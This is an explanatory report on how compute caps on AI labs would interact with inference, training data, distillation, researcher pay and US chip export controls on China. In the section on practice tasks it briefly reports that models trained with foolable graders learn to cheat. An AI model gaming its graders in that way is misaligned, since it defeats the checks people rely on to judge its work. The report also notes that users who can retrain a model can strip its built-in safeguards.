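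Spending per task can rise because a lab is replacing training with inference, or because its AI systems are taking on bigger jobs, as Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. If a job would take a person ten times as long and takes an AI ten times as much compute, the AI's cost relative to the person's is unchanged. Greenblatt therefore suggests measuring inference costs as a share of what a person would cost.

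### What counts as training?

Inference can also improve the next model. A lab can let its model reason at length or make many attempts, keep the best answers, and train a new model to produce them directly. It can then repeat the process with the new model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched for better moves than its first guess, trained on the results, and repeated the process. After 40 days it had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best human players. Without search it still reached 3,055, the level of a professional. Ord (2025) gives this example in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* and considers it unclear whether language models could improve as much by this method. It might work only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where software can verify answers.

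A cap's effect therefore depends on which operations it counts. Suppose a lab under a cap of 10^26 operations wants 1 trillion tokens of worked solutions, and its model makes 100 attempts for each solution worth keeping. With the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, the attempts take 4 × 10^25 operations, or 40 percent of the allowance if the cap counts them. If it doesn't, the lab can generate as much as it can afford. According to Ord, inference used during training does count towards the European Union's threshold, but the duties apply only once the developer puts the model on the EU market.

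Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's published charts, that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. This suggests that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for inference, though Epoch AI replies that the data behind the estimate are thin and that training methods have probably improved since. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make good use of long reasoning. In Ord's comparison of two Claude models, it let the newer one benefit from reasoning about 30 times as long, and this longer reasoning accounted for most of the improvement. A cap that counts reinforcement learning could therefore also limit what a lab gains from inference.

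Researchers have proposed several rules for counting compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and set a separate limit of 10^23 for everything after pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They would also allow for up to a tenfold reduction in compute when a model is built from another model. They want thresholds to take inference into account too, which is harder because a developer can't know before release how much compute users will use on each task.

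### Governing inference

Ord expects a shift to inference to affect the deployment, security and monitoring of AI as well as the thresholds. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level, the same chips can run only 1 percent as many copies. The first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers. Anyone who stole such a model would still have to pay to run it, although someone who wanted only a few answers, for example about biological weapons, might be able to afford that. Labs can also spread inference over many smaller data centres, which governments would find harder to monitor than one large training site.

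To show how a threshold could fail, Ord describes a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27. Epoch AI's 2023 estimates are less favourable to inference. In them, a thousandfold saving in training compute requires at least 100,000 times more inference and is possible only for tasks whose answers are easy to check. Ord would keep the thresholds but have regulators judge models by what they can do with a large inference budget. Ord also raises the option of a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length.

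In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Commercial providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them, but Ansari rates none as adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Users who can retrain a model can also remove its built-in safeguards. Checking customers is harder for inference than for training, because a cloud company sees a few large, long training jobs but enormous numbers of small inference requests, many sent by software.

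Some figures in this debate are repeated without their original conditions. Ansari writes that extra inference might cut the training needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, but omits that, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, this would take 100 to 1,000 times more inference. Ansari also writes that the EU's rules do not address inference, although Ord notes that the accompanying code of practice requires developers to account for it. Pistillo and Villalobos apply Epoch AI's most favourable trade-off between training and inference to mathematics and coding in general, but Epoch AI had seen it only for coding problems and formal proofs.

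### Do better models gain more from inference?

If training makes each unit of inference more productive, a lab with weakly trained models gains less from inference. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives this effect in a simple mathematical model, in which training raises the return to extra attempts until the effect levels off.

AISI found something similar when it measured the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened this from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 to 14 hours at the current frontier. The second gain is much larger in hours but only slightly larger in proportion (sevenfold rather than sixfold). Inputs that multiply together also raise each other's returns, so a larger gain in hours doesn't prove that σ is below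 1. But across the past year's models, AISI's trend in task length was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, so the proportional gains have grown too.

Newer models also have better algorithms, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla comes closer to isolating it by comparing two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger of which used nine times as much training compute. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one did. The smaller model gained more from them on tau2-bench, an easier test.

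The evidence suggests that inference can substitute for training compute over a limited range. If a cap cut training compute to a tenth of what a lab wanted, inference could often make up the difference on reasoning tasks, using 10 to 100 times the usual compute per task. If the cap cut it to a thousandth, inference could realistically make up the difference only for a few kinds of easily checked work. For other work, the two inputs would behave as complements. Under the milder cap, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is near 1, so contest theory predicts that equal rivals would not choose to spend much more on inference in the long run.

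## Can more or better data replace training compute?

A lab that has reached its limit on training operations can still improve its model considerably by training on better text, but collecting more text helps little.

### More text means a smaller model

During pretraining, researchers track a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes the loss L with the formula

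L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, A/N^a is the penalty for a small model, and B/D^b is the penalty for too little data. Training takes about 6ND operations, so under a fixed compute limit a lab that doubles the tokens has to halve the model.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that labs were making their models too large. For the compute DeepMind had spent on its Gopher model, the paper recommended training a model a quarter of the size on four times as much text. The resulting model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

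In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original Chinchilla paper's published constants fitted its data badly and implied a best mix of about 70 tokens per parameter. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085 and b = 0.3658. The table applies these values to a cap of 10^26 operations. The last column gives the compute a lab would need to get the same result with the best mix.

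| Training tokens | Parameters | Avoidable loss (L − E) | Equivalent compute at the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.085 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 16 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.063 | 10^26 |
| 160 trillion | 100 billion | 0.085 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 1,600 trillion | 10 billion | 0.165 | 4.4 × 10^23 |

A lab that trained on ten times the best amount of text would get a worse model, one it could have matched with less than a fifth of the compute. If the regulator lowered the cap to 10^25, the best amount of text would fall from 16 trillion tokens to about 5 trillion. The raw volume of text is therefore a complement to compute, and a tighter cap reduces demand for text.

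Later work has revised the details. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), both exponents are close to one third, so halving the avoidable loss takes about 64 times as much compute. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) raise the sum of the two penalties to a further power, because growing the model and the data together helps more than the sum of the separate gains. At frontier scale, their best ratio of tokens to parameters differs from the older formula's by up to 100-fold. The table's best mix is therefore uncertain, but their formula also has a point beyond which more text makes a capped model worse.

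Labs often go past that point to save on inference. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A capped lab might still want extra text for this reason, but it would be trading capability for lower inference costs.

### What better text is worth

Now suppose a lab finds better text, and the model learns as much from each token as from q ordinary ones. The loss then depends on N and qD. The cap still limits N × D to C/6, so N × qD can reach qC/6, as if the regulator had multiplied the cap by q. In this simple model, quality and compute multiply, so σ is 1. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) similarly adds a quality term to the scaling law and links it to the effective size of the dataset.

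Filtering is the best-measured way to raise q. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 models that Apple researchers trained on web pages chosen by a small classifier for their similarity to test questions. To reach the same performance, this method needed 4.7 times less compute than training on unfiltered data and 2.1 times less than using a strong public filter. It still matched or beat the public filter when the researchers scored the models on tests they hadn't used to select pages. Labs already filter their data, so the 2.1-fold saving is the better guide to what a capped lab could gain, and it would offset only a small part of a tenfold cut in compute.

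A second experiment found a larger saving in one stage of training. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports on a 30-billion-parameter model whose second stage used 200 billion tokens, with filtered web text, instead of the usual 2 trillion. The model kept most of that stage's benefit with about a tenth of the compute. The first stage used as much compute as before, so the saving over the whole run was smaller.

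Filtering training data helps most when compute is scarce. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of many sizes on a small sample of the web and on five filtered versions of it. Unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute, because large models could learn something even from poor pages. The researchers estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token web archive might become the best choice at around 10^30 operations, 10,000 times the cap in the table.

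The amount of good text also matters. One widely used filter keeps about 1 percent of that archive, or 3.8 trillion tokens. At 10^26 operations, a lab would have to train on those tokens more than four times to reach 16 trillion, and repetition starts to lose its value after about four passes. At 10^25, it would need fewer than one and a half passes. A tighter cap therefore lets a lab filter more strictly, which pushes σ for filtering somewhat above 1.

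### Experts and practice tasks

After pretraining, labs pay people to write examples, grade answers and build practice environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might be a copy of a shopping website or a software project with a bug. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually automatic, that scores the model's attempts.

Public experiments rarely measure how much compute this work saves, but the training method suggests why good tasks matter. The model learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. If the model solves a task 0.1 percent of the time, there is a 94 percent chance that 64 attempts will all fail, wasting the compute. If it solves a task 5 percent of the time, that chance is only 4 percent. By this rough measure, the second task produces a usable comparison about 15 times as often for the same compute.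 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry and report that buyers want a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. Buyers worry even more about graders that a model can fool, because training with them teaches the model to cheat.

Worked examples are less dependable. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's solutions to programming problems. Its average score fell from 7.1 to 6.9 out of 100, but its average best score over five attempts per problem rose from 15 to 20. Because a model wrote the solutions, the result may not apply to examples written by human experts.

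### Learning from another model

Distillation means training a student model on the output or judgements of a teacher model. In Ma's main experiment, the student wrote its own solutions, and the teacher supplied the probability it would have given to each token. The teacher was a copy of the student that had been improved through reinforcement learning, which took about 1,243 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The student needed about 57 GPU-hours to gain, on average, 85 percent of the teacher's improvement. In a comparison using a similar number of training tokens, the student's score rose to 14.0, while reinforcement learning without a teacher raised the score to 10.2.

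Another method reduces the student's training compute further. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports similar results to ordinary distillation with 10.6 times fewer GPU-hours on search tasks and 11.5 times fewer on mathematics.

Ma's method took more compute than reinforcement learning alone once the teacher's training is counted, so it saves compute only if the teacher already exists or can teach several students. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student. When Ma used two much better models, which scored 30 and 35 on their own, the student's score fell below 4. Its reasoning shrank from tens of thousands of tokens to a few thousand, apparently because those teachers assigned low probability to its way of reasoning.

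For a capped lab, the useful teachers are therefore models trained before the cap or by developers it doesn't cover, as when Chinese labs learn from American models. A rule that counted a teacher's training compute as part of the student's would remove much of this advantage.

### What labs pay

Licence prices vary widely. Before its 2024 stock-market listing, Reddit told investors that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's deal with News Corp that year at more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. That payment was compensation for past copying, but it shows other labs roughly what using books without permission can cost.

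Spending on experts has grown quickly. Mercor, which recruits professionals as contractors to train and test models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), which summarises The Information's account of a financial document. About 91 percent came from companies that develop foundation models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for some lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

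Barber and Denain give typical prices for environments, and the Chinese figures come from 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One reinforcement-learning task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Record of a user's behaviour in an app (China) | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($150–440) |
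| Full record of a piece of office work (China) | about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) |

The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which would cost several million dollars in total. Forbes put the six largest Chinese labs' spending with American data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

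Totals for individual labs are much less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that the company was spending tens of millions a year and expected three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Costs compiled by Epoch AI put an upper bound of about $2.9 billion on this spending in 2025. That is what remained for staff, data and everything else after research compute took $4.1 billion of Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion in expenses and serving customers took about $2.7 billion.

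Data is still cheap next to compute. Mercor's first-half revenue from all its model-developing clients was about $560 million, about 6 percent of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic alone spent on compute in the same six months. A lab could double its data budget with a modest share of the money a cap saved. It might not get twice as much useful data, because the people Barber and Denain interviewed found experts fairly easy to hire but quality hard to maintain as projects grew. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese buyers have started to test whether a dataset improves their models, and they blacklist suppliers of messy data.

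### Do exclusive deals create a second contest?

Two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones. Contest theory suggests that a lab might pay extra to keep the data from a rival. Suppose a dataset would make either of two equal labs 10 percent stronger in a contest for a prize of 100. If only one lab gets it, that lab has a 52.4 percent chance of winning and its rival has 47.6 percent. Buying the data instead of losing it to the rival is therefore worth 4.8, twice the 2.4 it would be worth if the rival wasn't interested. If both labs buy the data, their chances are equal again and the seller receives two payments.

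In that sense, exclusive data is a separate prize, but losing bidders pay nothing, so the bidding is more like an auction than a contest. The price premium is weak evidence that labs pay to shut out rivals, because a seller who could otherwise supply four or five labs has to charge about four or five times as much to replace the lost sales.

Most environments are easy to imitate, too. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies selling them. When Meta bought a large stake in the data supplier Scale AI in 2025, competing labs switched to other suppliers. Exclusivity matters more for records that only one company holds. Amazon, for example, blocks most AI agents from its site, and no contractor can recreate its customers' purchase histories.

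### Would a cap raise spending on data?

Much of what labs call data also requires compute. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that each reinforcement-learning task uses about $2,400 of compute, more than most tasks cost to buy. At the usual task prices, compute makes up 55 to 92 percent of the combined cost. Most of this compute is used to generate attempts at the tasks, as SemiAnalysis explains, so a limit on pretraining alone would not cover it.

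Data suppliers need computing too. Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Those salaries can't include pay for contractors, who receive two-thirds of revenue, so if Mercor roughly breaks even, inference takes at most about a quarter of its revenue. A cap on research compute would limit that spending only if it covered a lab's suppliers. Filtering and human writing need far less computing, so even a strict cap would have little effect on them.

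The effect on data budgets therefore depends on which operations the cap counts. If it counted only pretraining, labs would have spare chips for reinforcement learning and would probably pay more for environments and experts, but less for bulk text. If it also counted reinforcement learning, as California's threshold does, labs couldn't train on as many tasks, so they would need fewer. They might then pay more for the best tasks, which waste less of the allowed compute, but their total spending on data could easily fall.

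## Would a compute cap raise the price of AI researchers?

Labs can commission more data, but they can't quickly increase the supply of experienced researchers. In the summer of 2025 Meta, which had fallen behind in AI, started a bidding war for them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, according to Fortune (2025).

Meta disputed this. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that $100 million was some recruits' total pay, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Press reports also said that three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office received a $100 million bonus. One of them, Lucas Beyer, called the claim "fake news", according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025).

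The largest reported offer was Meta's to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab. It could have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's share price, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Tulloch turned it down, joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms, and announced his departure in September 2026. Nobody has confirmed that Meta paid any researcher $1 billion.

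### What company accounts show

Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*). It spent another $1.7 billion in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion in stock awards, according to its amended filing (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*). The third-quarter total is about $107,000 a month for each of its 5,300 employees (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). This average covers all staff, from researchers to salespeople.

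OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on staff in 2025, including £168 million in share awards. It had an average of 110 staff, so the total came to £2.3 million each. Its staff costs in 2024 were £60.7 million (Ingham 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

At both companies, stock made up about 65 percent of staff costs, so pay depends heavily on what investors think a lab is worth. If a compute cap made labs less valuable, new stock awards would probably shrink even if the labs wanted researchers as much as before.

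Meta doesn't publish what it pays individual researchers. It did expect employee pay to be the second-largest source of growth in its costs in 2026, after infrastructure, because of technical hires.

This money has moved many people between employers. Meta gained 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to People in AI figures that 虎嗅网 cites. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders in a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, said in July 2026 that she was leaving because she was exhausted, and news that she had joined OpenAI came two days later, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

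### Buying a company for its staff

A lab can also hire a whole team at once. In a "reverse acqui-hire", a large company hires a start-up's leaders and pays for a licence or a minority stake instead of buying the whole business. Microsoft hired its top AI executive through a deal that included a $650 million licensing fee, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). In a letter to the antitrust agencies, US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) list more recent examples, including Nvidia's deal with the chip company Groq and the hiring of the founders of Windsurf, which makes coding software.

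These sums overstate what companies paid to hire people. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, but it also received a large stake in the company.

A company can't own the researchers it pays for, and they can leave. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence from the chatbot company Character.AI and the return of its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer. Shazeer left Google again in 2026.

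### Why higher pay adds little research

Learning to run a very large training project takes years and requires access to thousands of chips, which few companies have. A Chinese headhunter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in the country could lead large-scale pretraining (智能涌现, *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*). Higher pay will attract more students to the field, but they will need time to gain that experience.

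In the short run, labs gain top researchers mostly by hiring them away from other labs. If two labs bid a researcher's pay up by $10 million, the world gets about the same amount of research, and $10 million moves from shareholders to the researcher. Economists call this a transfer. Spending on chips, by contrast, uses up electricity, materials and factory time.

Some bidding does add research, because a researcher may do better work with different colleagues and people who change employers take knowledge with them. Chinese researchers use the word "recipe" for the choices behind a successful model, such as its size, its mix of data and the tricks used in training. 智能涌现 gives the example of Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024 and helped ByteDance make rapid progress with models that handle images and video. The old employer still knows the recipe after such a move, so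 the labs become more alike. In the contest model, labs spend more when they are more evenly matched.

A lab can also gain by hiring a researcher away from a rival. With two equal labs, a star hired from the rival is worth twice as much as an equally good hire from elsewhere. The same is true of a dataset the rival would otherwise get. With four equal labs and a prize of 100, a star who makes any lab 10 percent stronger is worth 1.8 if hired from elsewhere and 2.4 if hired from a rival. The extra gain is smaller than in the two-lab case because the other two labs also benefit from the weakened rival without paying. According to 虎嗅网, buyers base their bids on what they would lose if a competitor got the person. Bidding this way makes most sense when only two labs are close to the lead.

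### How a cap would change pay

The following calculation does not come from any of the sources. Two equal labs compete for a prize of 100, and each spends 12.5 on compute and 12.5 on researchers. Each initially costs 1 per unit. The supply of researchers is fixed at 25 units, so each lab employs 12.5, whatever the wage. A rule then caps each lab's compute at 2.

As in the earlier contest between equal rivals, each lab wants to spend 25s on researchers, where s is labour's share of influence on the lab's strength. With 12.5 units of labour and y units of compute,

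s = 12.5^ρ/(12.5^ρ + y^ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Because the labs can't add to the supply of researchers, the wage w has to adjust until 12.5 units cost exactly what each lab wants to spend:

w = 25s/12.5.

Without a cap, y is 12.5, so s is one half and the wage, w, is 1. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2, the cap raises s to √12.5/(√12.5 + √2), or 0.71, and the wage to 1.43. If σ is 1, the cap changes neither. If σ is 0.5, the cap lowers s to 0.14 and the wage to 0.28.

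The labs actually divide their spending less evenly. Staff accounted for 26 percent of Anthropic's combined spending on staff and compute in the first half of 2026, and about 15 percent in the third quarter. The last column of the table therefore starts with 5 spent on researchers and 20 on compute, and cuts compute by the same 84 percent.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Change in pay if researchers start with half of spending | Change in pay if they start with a fifth |
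|---|---|---|
| Infinite (efforts add) | +72% | +205% |
| 2 | +43% | +92% |
| 1 (efforts multiply) | none | none |
| 0.5 | −72% | −81% |

A compute cap can nearly double researchers' pay when they are a small part of the budget and a good substitute for compute, because the money it shifts from compute to pay is then large compared with the existing payroll.

At σ = 2 with equal starting shares, the cap reduces each lab's spending on compute by 10.5. Of that, 5.4 goes to its researchers in higher pay, and the lab keeps the other 5.1. A regulator who looked only at the labs' total spending would therefore see only about half of the saving in real resources.

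Pay is unlikely to fall by 72 percent even if σ is 0.5, because researchers can leave for other work. If other employers would take them all at their old pay, the wage wouldn't fall, but each lab would employ only about half as many researchers. China has seen something like this on a small scale. According to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), recruiters told Tech Planet that only about a dozen companies there can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the big internet companies within a year, some to start companies or to lead AI projects in older industries. Top pay still reached 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million.

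### Do researchers need the compute?

Some estimates of σ between researchers and research compute are above 1 and others are below it, so we can't tell from them which row of the table applies. There is also evidence from recruiting. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2025 that the researchers he was recruiting asked for as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible. According to ChinaTechNews, vast computing clusters were also among the things that drew researchers to China's largest technology companies.

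This suggests that compute and researchers are complements, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Researchers prefer a lab with more chips if chips make their work more productive, which is true in this model for any finite σ. A cap lowers their pay only if σ is below 1.

The researchers were also comparing one lab with another, whereas a cap would apply to all of them. A lab with unusually large clusters can now use them to attract researchers. If a cap gave every lab the same amount of research compute, that lab would lose this advantage and might have to pay more to keep its staff. Labs also compete through their missions and colleagues. Fortune (2025) quotes Deedy Das, an investor whose firm has a stake in Anthropic, as saying that several researchers turned Meta down for OpenAI or Anthropic. Mission may now matter less to people joining Anthropic, as 新智元 reports that its chief executive,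 Dario Amodei, has warned staff that more people are joining for the money.

The effect on pay also depends on which operations the cap counts. By the OpenAI estimate cited earlier, a limit on training runs alone would free enough chips to give researchers at most 11 percent more compute for experiments. With equal shares, that would raise pay by about 5 percent if σ is 0.5 and lower it by about 3 percent if σ is 2. These changes are small and opposite in direction to those in the table. Large changes in pay would require a cap on research compute as a whole.

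### Who would gain most?

Headhunters quoted by 虎嗅网 justify high pay by the compute a researcher saves. Training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million, so someone who improves the training method can save the lab far more than their salary. Under a cap, the lab can't buy operations beyond the limit, which seems to make such researchers even more valuable.

Only when compute is hard to replace does the contest model support the claim that a cap would raise the price of AI researchers. Suppose a researcher makes one lab's compute go 10 percent further, and the rival lab has no such researcher. The improvement is worth a tenth of 25(1 − s) to the lab. With equal starting shares, that is 1.25 without a cap. With compute capped at 2, it is 2.2 if σ is 0.5, still 1.25 if σ is 1, and 0.7 if σ is 2. At all three values of σ, the cap makes each operation saved worth more, but it also leaves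 the lab with far fewer operations to save on.

Pay for people who save compute would therefore move in the opposite direction from other researchers' pay. If σ is 0.5, a lab might cut its general research staff while bidding 72 percent more for the engineers who make training efficient. Average pay could then fall while the best-known offers rose. For the many researchers who do both kinds of work, the two effects would partly cancel out.

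Formula One's cost cap may have had a similar effect on star designers, although there the rules also exempted the highest salaries.

### When AI supplies the labour

The calculation assumes that only people do research. Meta's output per engineer rose 30 percent between the start of 2025 and January 2026, mostly because of AI coding agents, according to its chief financial officer, Susan Li. The heaviest users' output rose 80 percent in a year. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) also quotes Zuckerberg saying that one very talented person could now finish projects that used to need big teams.

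The effect on pay depends on whether AI works as an extra researcher or makes each existing one more productive. If σ is 2, shares start equal and the cap is 2, pay would rise 43 percent without AI. If AI then doubles the amount of research labour at little cost by adding workers who can replace people, the wage falls to 0.78 times its level before the cap. If AI instead doubles what each person can do, the price of a given amount of research labour still falls to 0.78, but each researcher supplies twice as much and so earns 1.56 times the pre-cap wage.

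Zuckerberg's remark suggests a mixture of the two. The person who runs the project becomes more valuable, and the lab no longer needs the rest of the team for it.

AI systems that do research also run on chips, so the effect on human researchers' pay again depends on the type of cap. A cap on training compute would let a lab run as many of these systems as it could afford, which would limit any rise in pay. A cap on research compute that counted these systems would restrict both them and experiments. Human researchers would then be one of the few inputs a lab could still buy more of, and their pay would rise to the extent that they could do the work the AI systems would have done.

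Labs are already competing for the people who might automate research. Weng leads research at OpenAI on AI systems that improve AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as making such systems its core business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build them.

### Could labs agree to stop bidding?

If much of the money labs saved under a cap went to researchers, the labs would have a strong reason to agree to limit pay or hiring. American antitrust law forbids such agreements. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies for promising not to recruit one another's employees. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit brought by employees. A government cap on compute would not by itself allow labs to make similar promises.

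A lab acting alone can try to keep its researchers with a non-compete clause, which bars them from joining a rival for some time after they leave. California, where most leading American labs are based, enforces almost none of these clauses. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a court blocked the rule and the agency abandoned it in 2025. China allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. Non-competes can weaken bidding for researchers, but a researcher who has to wait before starting a new job may do no research in the meantime.

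The FTC has also begun to examine reverse acqui-hires. Companies must normally report mergers above a threshold ($133.9 million in 2026), and the agency wants to know whether they structure these deals to avoid reporting them. FTC commissioner Mark Meador said in January that the agency could examine a deal even if nobody had reported it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) adds that officials worry about deals that leave a young company unable to compete. Stricter enforcement would make it harder to hire a whole team at once, but labs could still make offers to its members one by one.

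American sports leagues can cap players' pay because negotiating the limit with a players' union protects it from most antitrust claims. The NCAA had no such agreement with college assistant coaches and lost in court after it capped their salaries. AI researchers at the leading American labs have no union that could negotiate a limit, so a joint cap on their pay would probably need a new law.

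## How did Chinese labs respond to limits on chips?

US export controls on China, in place since October 2022, are the nearest thing to a real compute limit on frontier developers. American companies may not sell their best AI chips there, so Chinese labs have had to work with weaker chips or fewer of them.

These controls differ from a common cap in three ways. They restrict only one side, so Chinese labs can learn from rivals who buy as many chips as they can afford. They also limit hardware rather than training runs, so a lab that is short of chips has fewer for experiments and for running its models. A cap on training compute would leave it free to do more of both. And the US government has changed the rules repeatedly, which has given buyers time to stock up.

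Contest theory predicts a weaker shift to uncapped inputs when only one side is capped. The table uses the earlier example of two equal rivals competing for a prize of 100, with a cap of 2 on one activity. The last three columns show a new calculation in which the cap applies to only one rival.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Spending on the uncapped activity if both are capped | Capped rival's spending if only one is capped | Free rival's spending | Capped rival's chance of winning |
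|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.9 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 40% |
| 1 (efforts multiply) | 12.5 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 24% |

Without a cap, each rival would spend 12.5. A one-sided cap makes the contest lopsided, which discourages both. So if the controls did lead Chinese labs to put more effort into efficiency, σ would have to be clearly above 1.

### Four years of changing rules

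The first rule, in October 2022, stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China, with slower links between chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the revisions of October 2023 and December 2024 as closing loopholes and further restricting chipmaking tools. The 2023 revision banned the H800, and Nvidia replaced it with the H20, which is less efficient for training but good at running models.

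In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) explains that the system also put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations under export control for the first time. The Trump administration began to require licences for the H20 in April, announced in May that it would drop the worldwide system, and let H20 sales resume that summer.

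A January 2026 rule went further by having the government consider sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026). The best chips are still banned.

The latest change, on 16 November 2026, requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Earlier controls covered the physical export of chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company could lawfully train a model on rented chips in a Malaysian data centre. Sellers also need new licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

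### How short of chips are Chinese labs?

At first the controls did not limit Chinese labs very much. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) cited reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips from the same generation as the H100, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that the major American labs had two to three times as many. Some of DeepSeek's chips were models that Nvidia sold legally before a ban, and others were H20s.

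The gap has probably grown since. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that America has about nine times as much total AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks the 3.5-fold advantage might make research 1.9 times as fast, which implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute.

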